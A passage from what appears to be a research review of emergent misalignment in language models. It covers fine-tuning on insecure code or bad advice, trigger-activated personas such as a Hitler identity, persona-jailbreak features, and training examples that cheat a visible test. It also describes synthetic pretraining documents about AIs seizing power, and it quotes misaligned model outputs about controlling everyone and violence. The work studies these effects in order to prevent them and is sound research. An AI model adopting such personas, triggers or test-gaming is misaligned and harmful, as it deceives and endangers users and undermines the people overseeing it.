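The mixture formula shows how a request can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a probability of 0.01 that the Assistant is a saboteur. A careful assistant would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1 percent of the time, and a saboteur would do so 80 percent of the time. After one insecure answer to an ordinary request, Bayes' rule raises the saboteur's probability to about 0.45, so the selection gradient (posterior minus prior) is about 0.44. If the user asks for vulnerable code,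 both characters supply it 80 percent of the time, so the probability stays at 0.01 and the gradient is zero.

A defender of the format view could reply that the request is part of the text too. The answers fit the requests in one dataset but not in the other, so a model could learn to give users something worse than they asked for without representing any writer. That would explain the bad medical advice but not the praise for Nazis, which isn't a worse version of anything users asked for.

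Later work complicates this contrast. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 percent. In GPT-4.1, the innocent reason seems to have limited the misaligned character to teaching contexts instead of preventing it.

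*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls the teaching control "a graded quantity, not a floor". It cites Dickson's study of open-weight models, in which the teaching control produced significantly more misalignment than no fine-tuning, but less than the original insecure code. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment rates did not distinguish the teaching control from the insecure code.

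### How far to trust the rates

The figure of 20 percent depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight questions because they had already produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten.

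These problems affect the absolute rates more than they affect comparisons. Betley and colleagues put the same questions to the models trained on insecure code and on the teaching version, so a lenient judge would raise both rates. But when two kinds of training differ by only a few points, which one looks worse could depend on the choice of judge or questions.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories and used them to compare models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open-weight models, only two showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure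 code, it described hunting the person down with a gun. Like the question about the lost wallet, this prompt has nothing to do with programming.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the last copy without a significant effect had already learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task. The models therefore seem to learn to write insecure code before they take on most of the character of someone who writes it. This fits poorly with the simplest speaker account, in which a model learns the habit by becoming that kind of character. However, each copy produced only 720 completions, so a small early change could have gone unnoticed.

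The training method also matters. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code, this method made 3.4 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for full fine-tuning on the same data. This difference suggests that the examples alone don't determine which writer a model selects.

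Another objection is that some apparently broad changes may be tied to the training format. When Betley and colleagues made their questions look more like programming tasks, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from 20 to 65 percent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python template.

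So format can determine whether the misaligned character appears. It does not limit what the character talks about, because the questions under the Python template were still about wishes and money. A reader similarly recognises a kind of writer from the layout of a page and then expects certain opinions. When a format brings out opinions on unrelated subjects, it has part of the effect that the speaker view attributes to an inferred writer.

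Researchers can also mistake more of the trained behaviour for a new trait. If a model trained on insecure code then helps to write malware, it has not necessarily changed in any broader way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that leaves out questions on the training subject. This is a stricter test than the probit line of Mukherjee and colleagues, which follows one behaviour from topic to topic. The benchmark's 3,202 items measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

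Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways. They also cite an earlier observation that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice tends to produce models that recommend harmful things. This is roughly how a saboteur and a quack would differ, and a single "evil" setting shared by every fine-tuned model would not produce such a difference. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variation in how the models misbehaved may be chance.

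### Old names for birds

Insecure code is harmful in itself, so experiments with it can't show whether fine-tuning on harmless text also gives a model the writer's other traits. Betley and colleagues tested this in a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They collected 208 obsolete names for American birds from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, published in the 1830s, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give these names when asked for a bird species.

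The model began to answer questions on other subjects as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Nothing in the training data mentioned the number of US states, new weapons or the roles of men and women. The training answers were only names, with no sentences that could teach the model an old-fashioned style. To generalise this way, the model had to connect the names with their period, and the period with what else people believed at the time.

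This is the clearest case of a model inferring from very little text when that text was written. It is weaker evidence that the model inferred the kind of book, because a naturalist and a politician of the 1830s would both give an outdated number of states, and the test counted any nineteenth-century answer.

The effect was much weaker in open-weight models until researchers added contrasting examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer users called Michael with archaic names and users called James or Alice with names from the same book that are still in use. With 600 archaic examples alone, at most 10 percent of answers to Michael's other questions sounded like the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 current names for the other users raised the rate to 71.9 percent for Qwen and 77.3 percent for Gemma,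 while the rate for James and Alice stayed low.

More training doesn't explain the rise. When Gemma trained for as long and on as many examples, but with 100 archaic names instead of 600, the rate was only 7.7 percent. The kind of contrast also mattered a lot. The table gives the percentage of answers to Michael that were nineteenth-century. In the first three rows, 200 of the 5,000 training examples had archaic names.

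| Examples for the other users | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Names from Audubon's book still in use | 39.8 | 32.0 |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0 | 45.7 |
| General instructions, in separate runs | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |

The first row is close to the matched comparison that the format view requires. Both users receive the name of a bird in the same layout, and both sets of names cover the same species, so only the age of the names differs. When Clarke and colleagues corrected five wrong pairings in the list, Qwen's rate rose further, to 77.5 percent. Topic, format and quality can't easily explain why the model then gives Michael a different account of modern medicine.

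Clarke and colleagues suggest why the contrast matters. With archaic names alone, the old-fashioned answers could go with either questions about birds or Michael, and training favours the questions about birds. Including other users' requests for birds, answered with current names, rules out that association. If this is right, a small model may infer a period from the names but connect it only to the task, and a test on other subjects would miss the inference.

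The percentages are probably too high. Clarke and colleagues hand-checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had labelled nineteenth-century and found a coherent character in 55.5 percent of them. If the same share applied to the first row, Gemma's 74.3 percent would fall to about 41 percent. Many of the other answers contained archaic or historical fragments without a consistent speaker. These fragments also appeared only for Michael, so the training had evidently affected them, but they look more like borrowed vocabulary than the speech of a person with a point of view.

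In a more disturbing example from the same paper, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer (Wagner). None of the answers was harmful or gave Hitler's name. Each question included an unusual formatting instruction, and the researchers mixed the set with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues used that formatting with models fine-tuned on this mixture, GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler in 31 percent of answers when asked its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of the standard questions. Without the formatting, it behaved normally.

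Fine-tuning on Hitler's tastes and biographical details led the model to take on his name and politics too. The speaker view predicts this, and a rule about bad answers can't explain it because the training answers were harmless. But Hitler is one of the most written-about people in history, so the model could have learned from biographies that these facts go together. The typical CTF player has no such biography, so a model would have to work out that person's other traits from many separate pages.

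### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a request can change what a training answer implies about the speaker, developers can use this deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but was much less misaligned elsewhere than when trained without the instruction. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this misalignment fell from roughly 20 percent to 3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

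In the mixture, this instruction changes the prior. Suppose it raises the saboteur's starting probability to 0.90. Insecure code then raises the probability to about 0.999, so the selection gradient is 0.10, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary request. Because the saboteur's probability was already high, the code adds little information about who is speaking.

The prompt has to describe the behaviour to prevent most of the misalignment. Tan and colleagues compared two nearly identical prompts about a model that writes code for users. Most of the misalignment was prevented when the prompt mentioned that the code often has a subtle error, but not when it mentioned only that users often ask for code. Adding an extra instruction therefore can't by itself explain the result. Tan and colleagues also interpret the original teaching control as a form of inoculation in the user's own words.

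But inoculation also works when no character is involved. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but often still used capitals. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the resulting errors. It is hard to see how a change of speaker would contribute to that result.

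Tan and colleagues therefore offer a more general explanation. An instruction that makes the training answers less surprising leaves less for the model to change, so less of the behaviour spreads. Inferring a speaker would make an answer less surprising, but so would any other useful cue. The success of inoculation is therefore compatible with the speaker view but is not strong evidence for it.

In one of their smaller experiments, they taught Qwen2.5-7B that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" as the only extra instruction. This reduced the spread of Spanish about as much as an instruction that named the language. So a character's name can stand in for a trait the model has learned to expect from that character. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not say why.

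Wichers and colleagues tested how well the method preserves useful skills. They trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one visible test but failed the others. With the best instructions, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse.

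They also found that the instructions that best brought out a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing it afterwards. The correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, which used the Qwen base model, none of the instructions produced cheating before training, yet several helped prevent it when used in training. An instruction may make a cheating answer more probable without making it probable enough to appear in a sample.

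Small changes of wording can matter more than one would expect from a speaker account. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", although a reader would imagine the same assistant in both cases.

Inoculation also does not remove the unwanted character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with harmless system prompts. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back substantial misalignment, but it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

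When training on the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this nearly stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when there was no system prompt. With the instruction restored, it did so almost every time, compared with 31 percent without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought Hitler back in many answers. The model seems to have connected the character with the instruction's words more than with its meaning.

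This only partly fits Zhao and colleagues' theory of a default persona with local variations. The theory explains why behaviour learned under an evil prompt should not appear in ordinary chat. It does not explain why a prompt about truth or security should bring the behaviour back, since such prompts describe characters much closer to the default. The model may have learned to associate the character with any system prompt in a certain format.

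Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared inoculation with four other ways to limit the damage. The best method overall was to mix in general examples to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than a misaligned one does. In the mixture formula, these examples most favour the well-behaved speaker, although the method would also work if the two models differed only in style.

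### Tastes, crude jokes and forum arguments

Most of these experiments use text that a language model wrote to demonstrate a behaviour. Researchers have studied differences in taste, tone or community far less, although these are closer to what distinguishes a forum from a textbook.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in which an assistant expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The two datasets had the same topics and layout, and the unpopular tastes were harmless. A possible explanation, based on the speaker, is that people who announce such tastes are often contrarians who enjoy provoking others, and that the model learned to play one.

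The "malicious, evil" instruction also reduced this misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associated the odd tastes with ill intent, and that the instruction accounted for that intent. They may be right, but they compared the instruction with placebo instructions on the insecure code, not the aesthetic data, so it is less certain that the instruction's meaning caused the reduction here.

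Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found misalignment in 5.88 percent of coherent answers. They also trained the model on crude but harmless answers about excrement, and the rate was 4.52 percent. They regard these figures as a baseline for what any unusual training text might do. Text far from a model's normal output may partly undo its safety training, whoever seems to have written it. If so, finding 5 percent misalignment after training on harmful text is not enough to show that the harmful content caused it.

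The popular tastes don't show whether strangeness or the implied person causes the misalignment, because the model also assigns those tastes higher probability. A better control would use answers that are just as unusual but suggest someone kind, such as a person who knits jumpers for rescued penguins. Strangeness would be the cause if those answers produced as much misalignment as the recorder solos, and the implied person would be the better explanation if they produced none.

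Training on human writing has produced weaker effects than training on artificial examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which links the effect to features for kinds of character, found broad misalignment after training on bad advice that a model had written. After training on text by people, misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A dataset that one model wrote to illustrate bad advice is much more uniform than people's mistakes, which vary in cause and tone and so may not point to any one kind of writer. If so, the artificial experiments may overstate how readily a model picks up a character from ordinary web pages.

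In a rare example with forum text, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They chose replies that were both persuasive and abusive. They tested five instructions to write a mean or harassing reply, which they used only in training. Four of the five reduced abuse in the trained model's answers more than a safety instruction added at test time did. The answers also became slightly more persuasive.

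This shows that developers can separate abuse from persuasiveness when a set of forum posts contains both. It doesn't show whether the model also learned other traits of the people who wrote the posts. Wichers and colleagues tested the model on more posts from the same community and measured only abuse and persuasiveness. They did not ask it about money, honesty or anything else on which abusive Reddit users might differ from patient ones.

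No published experiment appears to have compared fine-tuning on CTF writeups with fine-tuning on textbook accounts of the same vulnerabilities. Researchers could adapt the matched comparison between CTF players and bank security staff, and add a third training set. This set would keep the wording of the writeups but replace signs of a contest with signs that the target was a real company's website. Training on it would show whether permission to break in affects which other traits the model picks up.

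## Which web pages a misaligned persona comes from

If fine-tuning on insecure code brings out a character the model learned in pretraining, researchers should be able to find that character in the model's activations and then look for pretraining text that resembles it. OpenAI researchers found such a character in GPT-4o, and in 2026 a group at the University of Bonn linked similar characters in smaller models to particular kinds of web page.

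### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight subjects, such as health or car maintenance. They then looked for the features behind the change:

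1. They gave 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment to the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured the change in each feature's average activation.
2. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.
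4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The SAE learned its features from the base model, so this procedure finds only characters that existed before fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest feature the toxic persona. When the researchers added its direction to GPT-4o and prompted the model to make one wish, the answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal information. Some of the steered answers were incoherent or broke off early.

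Fine-tuning on bad advice may activate this feature because the feature helps the model predict that advice. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. In the mixture formula, the toxic persona is a speaker, and bad advice increases its weight. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

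### A character who turns up in many genres

The passages that activate the toxic persona most strongly all have a morally questionable person speaking or being quoted, though the documents themselves have little in common. In one, a German fighter pilot of the Second World War jokes about shooting up a crowded market square. Another is Harry Potter fan fiction in which a character plots to trap Harry into marriage. Others include a story about a man selling a four-step system for seducing women and a news report on an award for sexist remarks.

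This is good evidence that the feature represents a kind of speaker, because the passages share neither a topic nor a format. The feature could instead be responding to violent vocabulary, since its direction is close to those of words such as "killing" and "executions", but the marriage plot contains no violence.

The speaker in these passages is usually someone other than the page's author. A journalist reported the pilot's jokes, and a fan invented the schemer. A fan-fiction site can therefore teach a model a lot about villains even if none of its members are villains, so researchers can't tell which characters a model will learn from a page just by knowing its source community.

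In chats, the feature activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It activates most on jailbreaks that assign the model a new character. Its peak activation separated these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. How the advice is wrong seems to affect which character appears, although the comparison of absurd answers used only one training run per dataset.

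### Four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight chat models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers about the same subject. For each feature *i* they then calculated

> Δᵢ = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy

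Learning about medicine changes both copies, so most of that effect cancels out. The misaligned copies gave between 17 and 35 percent misaligned answers, and the aligned copies at most 0.42 percent.

Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the 200 largest increases and decreases for each subject and chose 126 features by hand. When they added these to the aligned copies, 25 produced coherent misaligned answers. The last column gives the highest rate they list for each model with no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

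| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

Gemma 3's highest rate after fine-tuning was 35 percent, so steering with a single feature made it much more misaligned than fine-tuning did. Steering alone doesn't explain this, because in three of the models, features picked at random from those that had increased most produced an average best rate of 0.2 percent or less.

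The features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 feature led the model to demand worship, another to lay down rules for men and women, and a third to call for mass action. This looks more like several different characters than a single tendency toward evil. Strengthening a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant instead reduced misalignment after training on bad medical advice, from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

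### A million web pages

Vetter and colleagues next asked which web pages activate these features. They took one million pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, with equal numbers from 24 topics. For each page *y* and each of 23 features, they averaged the feature's activation over all the page's tokens:

> Zᵢ(y) = (1 / number of tokens in y) × Σₜ aᵢ(yₜ)

They used the average instead of the maximum so that a page would not rank highly because of one word.

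The top pages were mostly blogs, opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fandom pages that describe fictional characters. The link to villains was clearest for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona. Other features responded to pages about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts by abuse victims. Since the victims wrote these accounts, here too the features seem to respond to a character on the page instead of its author.

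The top pages for sarcasm features, by contrast, came from many genres and subjects, and for some features no topic made up more than 10 percent of the top 1,000. The pages shared mockery and irony, which are part of the writer's stance, so a classification by topic and format would not group them together.

### Training on the pages themselves

If the persona comes from these pages, fine-tuning on them might make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues tested this using one feature from each of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. They took each feature's top 50,000 pages, filtered them, and had a language model write a question that each remaining page could answer. After another round of scoring, they kept 1,000 pairs per feature and made two datasets from them.

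For the first dataset, GPT-4o-mini removed leftovers such as share buttons from each page but kept its content and tone. For the second, it used the page only as source material for a new question and answer. The researchers also made both kinds of dataset from random pages. The table gives the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate.

| Training data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
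|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pages, chosen by feature | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Edited pages, random | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs, chosen by feature | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs, random | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written pages never produced coherent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. At least 55 percent of Llama's answers were incoherent in every run. Synthetic pairs from the same pages made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.42 percent of answers and left it mostly coherent. Gemma 2 also reached 10.83 percent after training on pairs made from Gemma 3's pages, more than it reached with pairs from its own.

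The choice of pages also mattered. Gemma 3 gave 25 misaligned answers out of 240 after training on pairs from the chosen pages, compared with 19 out of 480 after training on pairs from random pages, an odds ratio of 2.82. Pooled over both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds ratio is 2.32 (95 percent confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51).

That interval is probably too narrow, because the answers are repeated responses to only eight questions, from a single training run per setting. Only one of the four comparisons was significant by itself. The two sets of pages also differed in more than the persona feature. A language model had scored the chosen pages for how far they normalised harmful behaviour, and Vetter and colleagues used these scores to select them. A fairer control would use pages with equally high scores that don't activate the feature.

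Even synthetic pairs from random pages produced 38 percent as much misalignment as those from the chosen pages in Gemma 3, and 60 percent as much in Gemma 2. This may be partly because the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to keep any dark tone and add no warnings.

### How different the two kinds of text really are

The contrast between human and synthetic text is less clear than the headline figures suggest, because an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent, and training on edited pages left few coherent answers. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9 percent were misaligned after training on the chosen pages and 7 percent after training on synthetic pairs. The figure was 11 percent after training on random edited pages, so the misalignment probably came largely from general damage to the model.

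Gentler training avoids the damage but leaves little difference to measure. At the lowest learning rate, with 500 edited pages, the Gemma models stayed coherent and gave one or two misaligned answers out of 240. With 1,000 synthetic pairs at the same rate, each model gave five. The experiment shows that the synthetic pairs misalign a model much more effectively than human writing does, but it doesn't show that human writing can't do it.

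A mismatch of format may explain the difference. Both datasets paired questions with answers, but a character's biography attached to an invented question still reads like a biography. A chat model trained on such pairs may learn to recite web pages, which would explain the incoherence. Li and colleagues found that format has a large effect even when the content stays the same. They rewrote bad medical advice and odd tastes in art as code, and insecure code as advice, which cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

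Alternatively, the difference may come from some property of model-written text, such as its uniformity. The OpenAI researchers found less than 1 percent misalignment in coherent models trained on human-written answers, although these answers were already in a question-and-answer format. The answers included wrong solutions to maths problems and vulnerable functions from real software, and training on them barely made the toxic persona more active.

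But human mistakes are a poor test of whether human writing can convey a malicious persona. Someone who leaves a security hole in real software is usually careless, so a model that is good at inferring who wrote a text should not infer malice from the code. When the OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o lightly rewrite some of these answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Model-written phrasing is therefore not harmful by itself, though it may make harmful content easier to learn.

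Vetter and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the synthetic pairs connect an existing persona to the Assistant. A page about a tyrant gives the model more information about tyrants, whereas an answer in a tyrant's voice is evidence about who the Assistant is. They also fine-tuned models on the raw top pages for each of the 23 features. The targeted feature became more active in 21 cases, but they tested three of the features for misalignment and found no coherent effect, so apparently a model can have a more active villain feature without speaking as a villain.

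Researchers need human-written replies in instruction format to separate these explanations. People would answer users' questions with material from the same pages, at the same length as the synthetic answers. If their replies misaligned a model as much as GPT-4o-mini's did, the web pages' format was the problem. If the replies were coherent but had no effect, the cause would more likely be something about model-written text.

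A further comparison is needed to test the idea that the persona has to become attached to the Assistant. Some replies could speak as the villain, while others describe the same villain from the outside. If the idea is right, only the replies in the villain's voice should cause misalignment.

In a related experiment, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026, *Concept Influence*) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a large set of assistant-style conversations written by people. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, so training on human replies need not damage this ability. Its score for evil, out of 100, rose only from about 0.5 to 2.3, but only 2 to 3 percent of the conversations were toxic, and nobody had selected them to resemble a villain's.

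### Whether these pages taught the model its villain

A page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Vetter and colleagues did not have the four models' pretraining data, so they can't tell whether the models ever saw these pages. They also didn't train a model without such pages to see whether the feature still formed. They chose the features by hand, mostly from descriptions written by language models, favoring those that mentioned jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm. They may have missed a persona whose description didn't mention these topics.

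Ranking text by activation is also an imperfect way to find what causes a behaviour. Kowal and colleagues compared it with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a model would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Ranking by activation was about 20 times faster and often worked just as well. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data had little to do with the trait, as when training on arithmetic mistakes made a model more evil.

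The direct test is to remove text and train again. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this with fine-tuning examples, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent.

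Examples that all look like bad advice can differ a lot in their effect. A classifier's harmfulness ratings explained only part of the difference, and length and prediction error explained little of it. The most influential examples also varied between models, so pages that matter for one model's misaligned persona may matter less for another's, even though synthetic pairs were exchanged successfully between the two Gemma models.

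The misaligned persona may not depend on any particular set of web pages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors from copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at 17 points in pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet.

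Researchers could extract a usable vector for evil after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and adding it to the finished chat model still made that model more evil. A model that learns this so early probably learns it from common kinds of text, and stories and arguments about bad people are common on the web. But the earliest vectors the researchers could extract had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so later pages could still change the character considerably.

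## Whether changing the voices in pretraining changes the assistant

To find out what a kind of text contributes to an assistant, researchers have to vary how much of it is in the pretraining data, give every model the same post-training, and compare the resulting assistants. Pretraining is expensive, so few teams have done this, and only with small models. But developers unintentionally change the mix of voices all the time when they filter training text for quality.

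### Whose writing a quality filter keeps

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 (2020) gave high scores to text that resembled Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest; for example, a doubling of local house prices went with a rise of about one percentage point in the score.

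Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower than those that didn't. Topic mattered much more. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. News from outlets with a poor record on facts scored about as high as news from reliable ones, so the filter did not select for accuracy.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) had more direct evidence of who the writers were. They collected 10.3 million websites that include a page describing their owner, and ran ten filters on other pages from the same sites. One filter was trained to recognise pages linked from Reddit. Keeping only the tenth of pages it scored highest would retain 43 percent of game developers' pages, and removing only the lowest-scoring tenth would discard 31 percent of home inspectors' pages.

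Topic generally predicted the quality scores better than an owner's location did, which fits the view that differences between sources are mostly differences in topic. But topic did not fully explain the scores, because nearly all the filters scored individuals higher than organisations writing about the same topic.

Filters for toxic or obscene text affect which people appear in a language model's training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four such filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual words caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged.

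Newer quality filters learn from different examples of good writing. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced the DCLM filter. Some of its examples were questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. The rest came from a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses this filter, and *Olmo 3* (2025) trains a similar one with two further collections of chatbot conversations. *Apertus* (2025) instead uses filters for educational and knowledge-rich pages. Some developers have a language model rate each page, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

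These filters change more than the balance of topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting unseen text. A model trained on their ordinary collection had a perplexity of 12.1. Perplexity rose to 12.9 when they trained on random pages in the same proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps, and to 14.7 when they trained on the pages the filter selected. Most of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each category, and it may partly be selecting for certain writers.

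Existing chatbots and the voters of one forum now help determine which web pages a new model learns from. A filter trained on their answers probably raises the share of patient explainers, the kind of people post-training would draw on to build an assistant. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the assistant more patient.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared assistants to test whether the many stories and papers on the web about AI systems that deceive people and seize power make a model behave worse. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional AI villains. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1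 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the rest to see whether any effect generalised. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI assistant.

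| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AI had a far larger effect than stories about bad AI, and only the stories about good AI affected scenarios that the documents did not cover. One possible reason is that the web already contains many AI villains, so a few more make little difference, but few examples of an AI facing such a choice and choosing well. This would support Marks and colleagues' recommendation that developers add positive AI characters to the training data.

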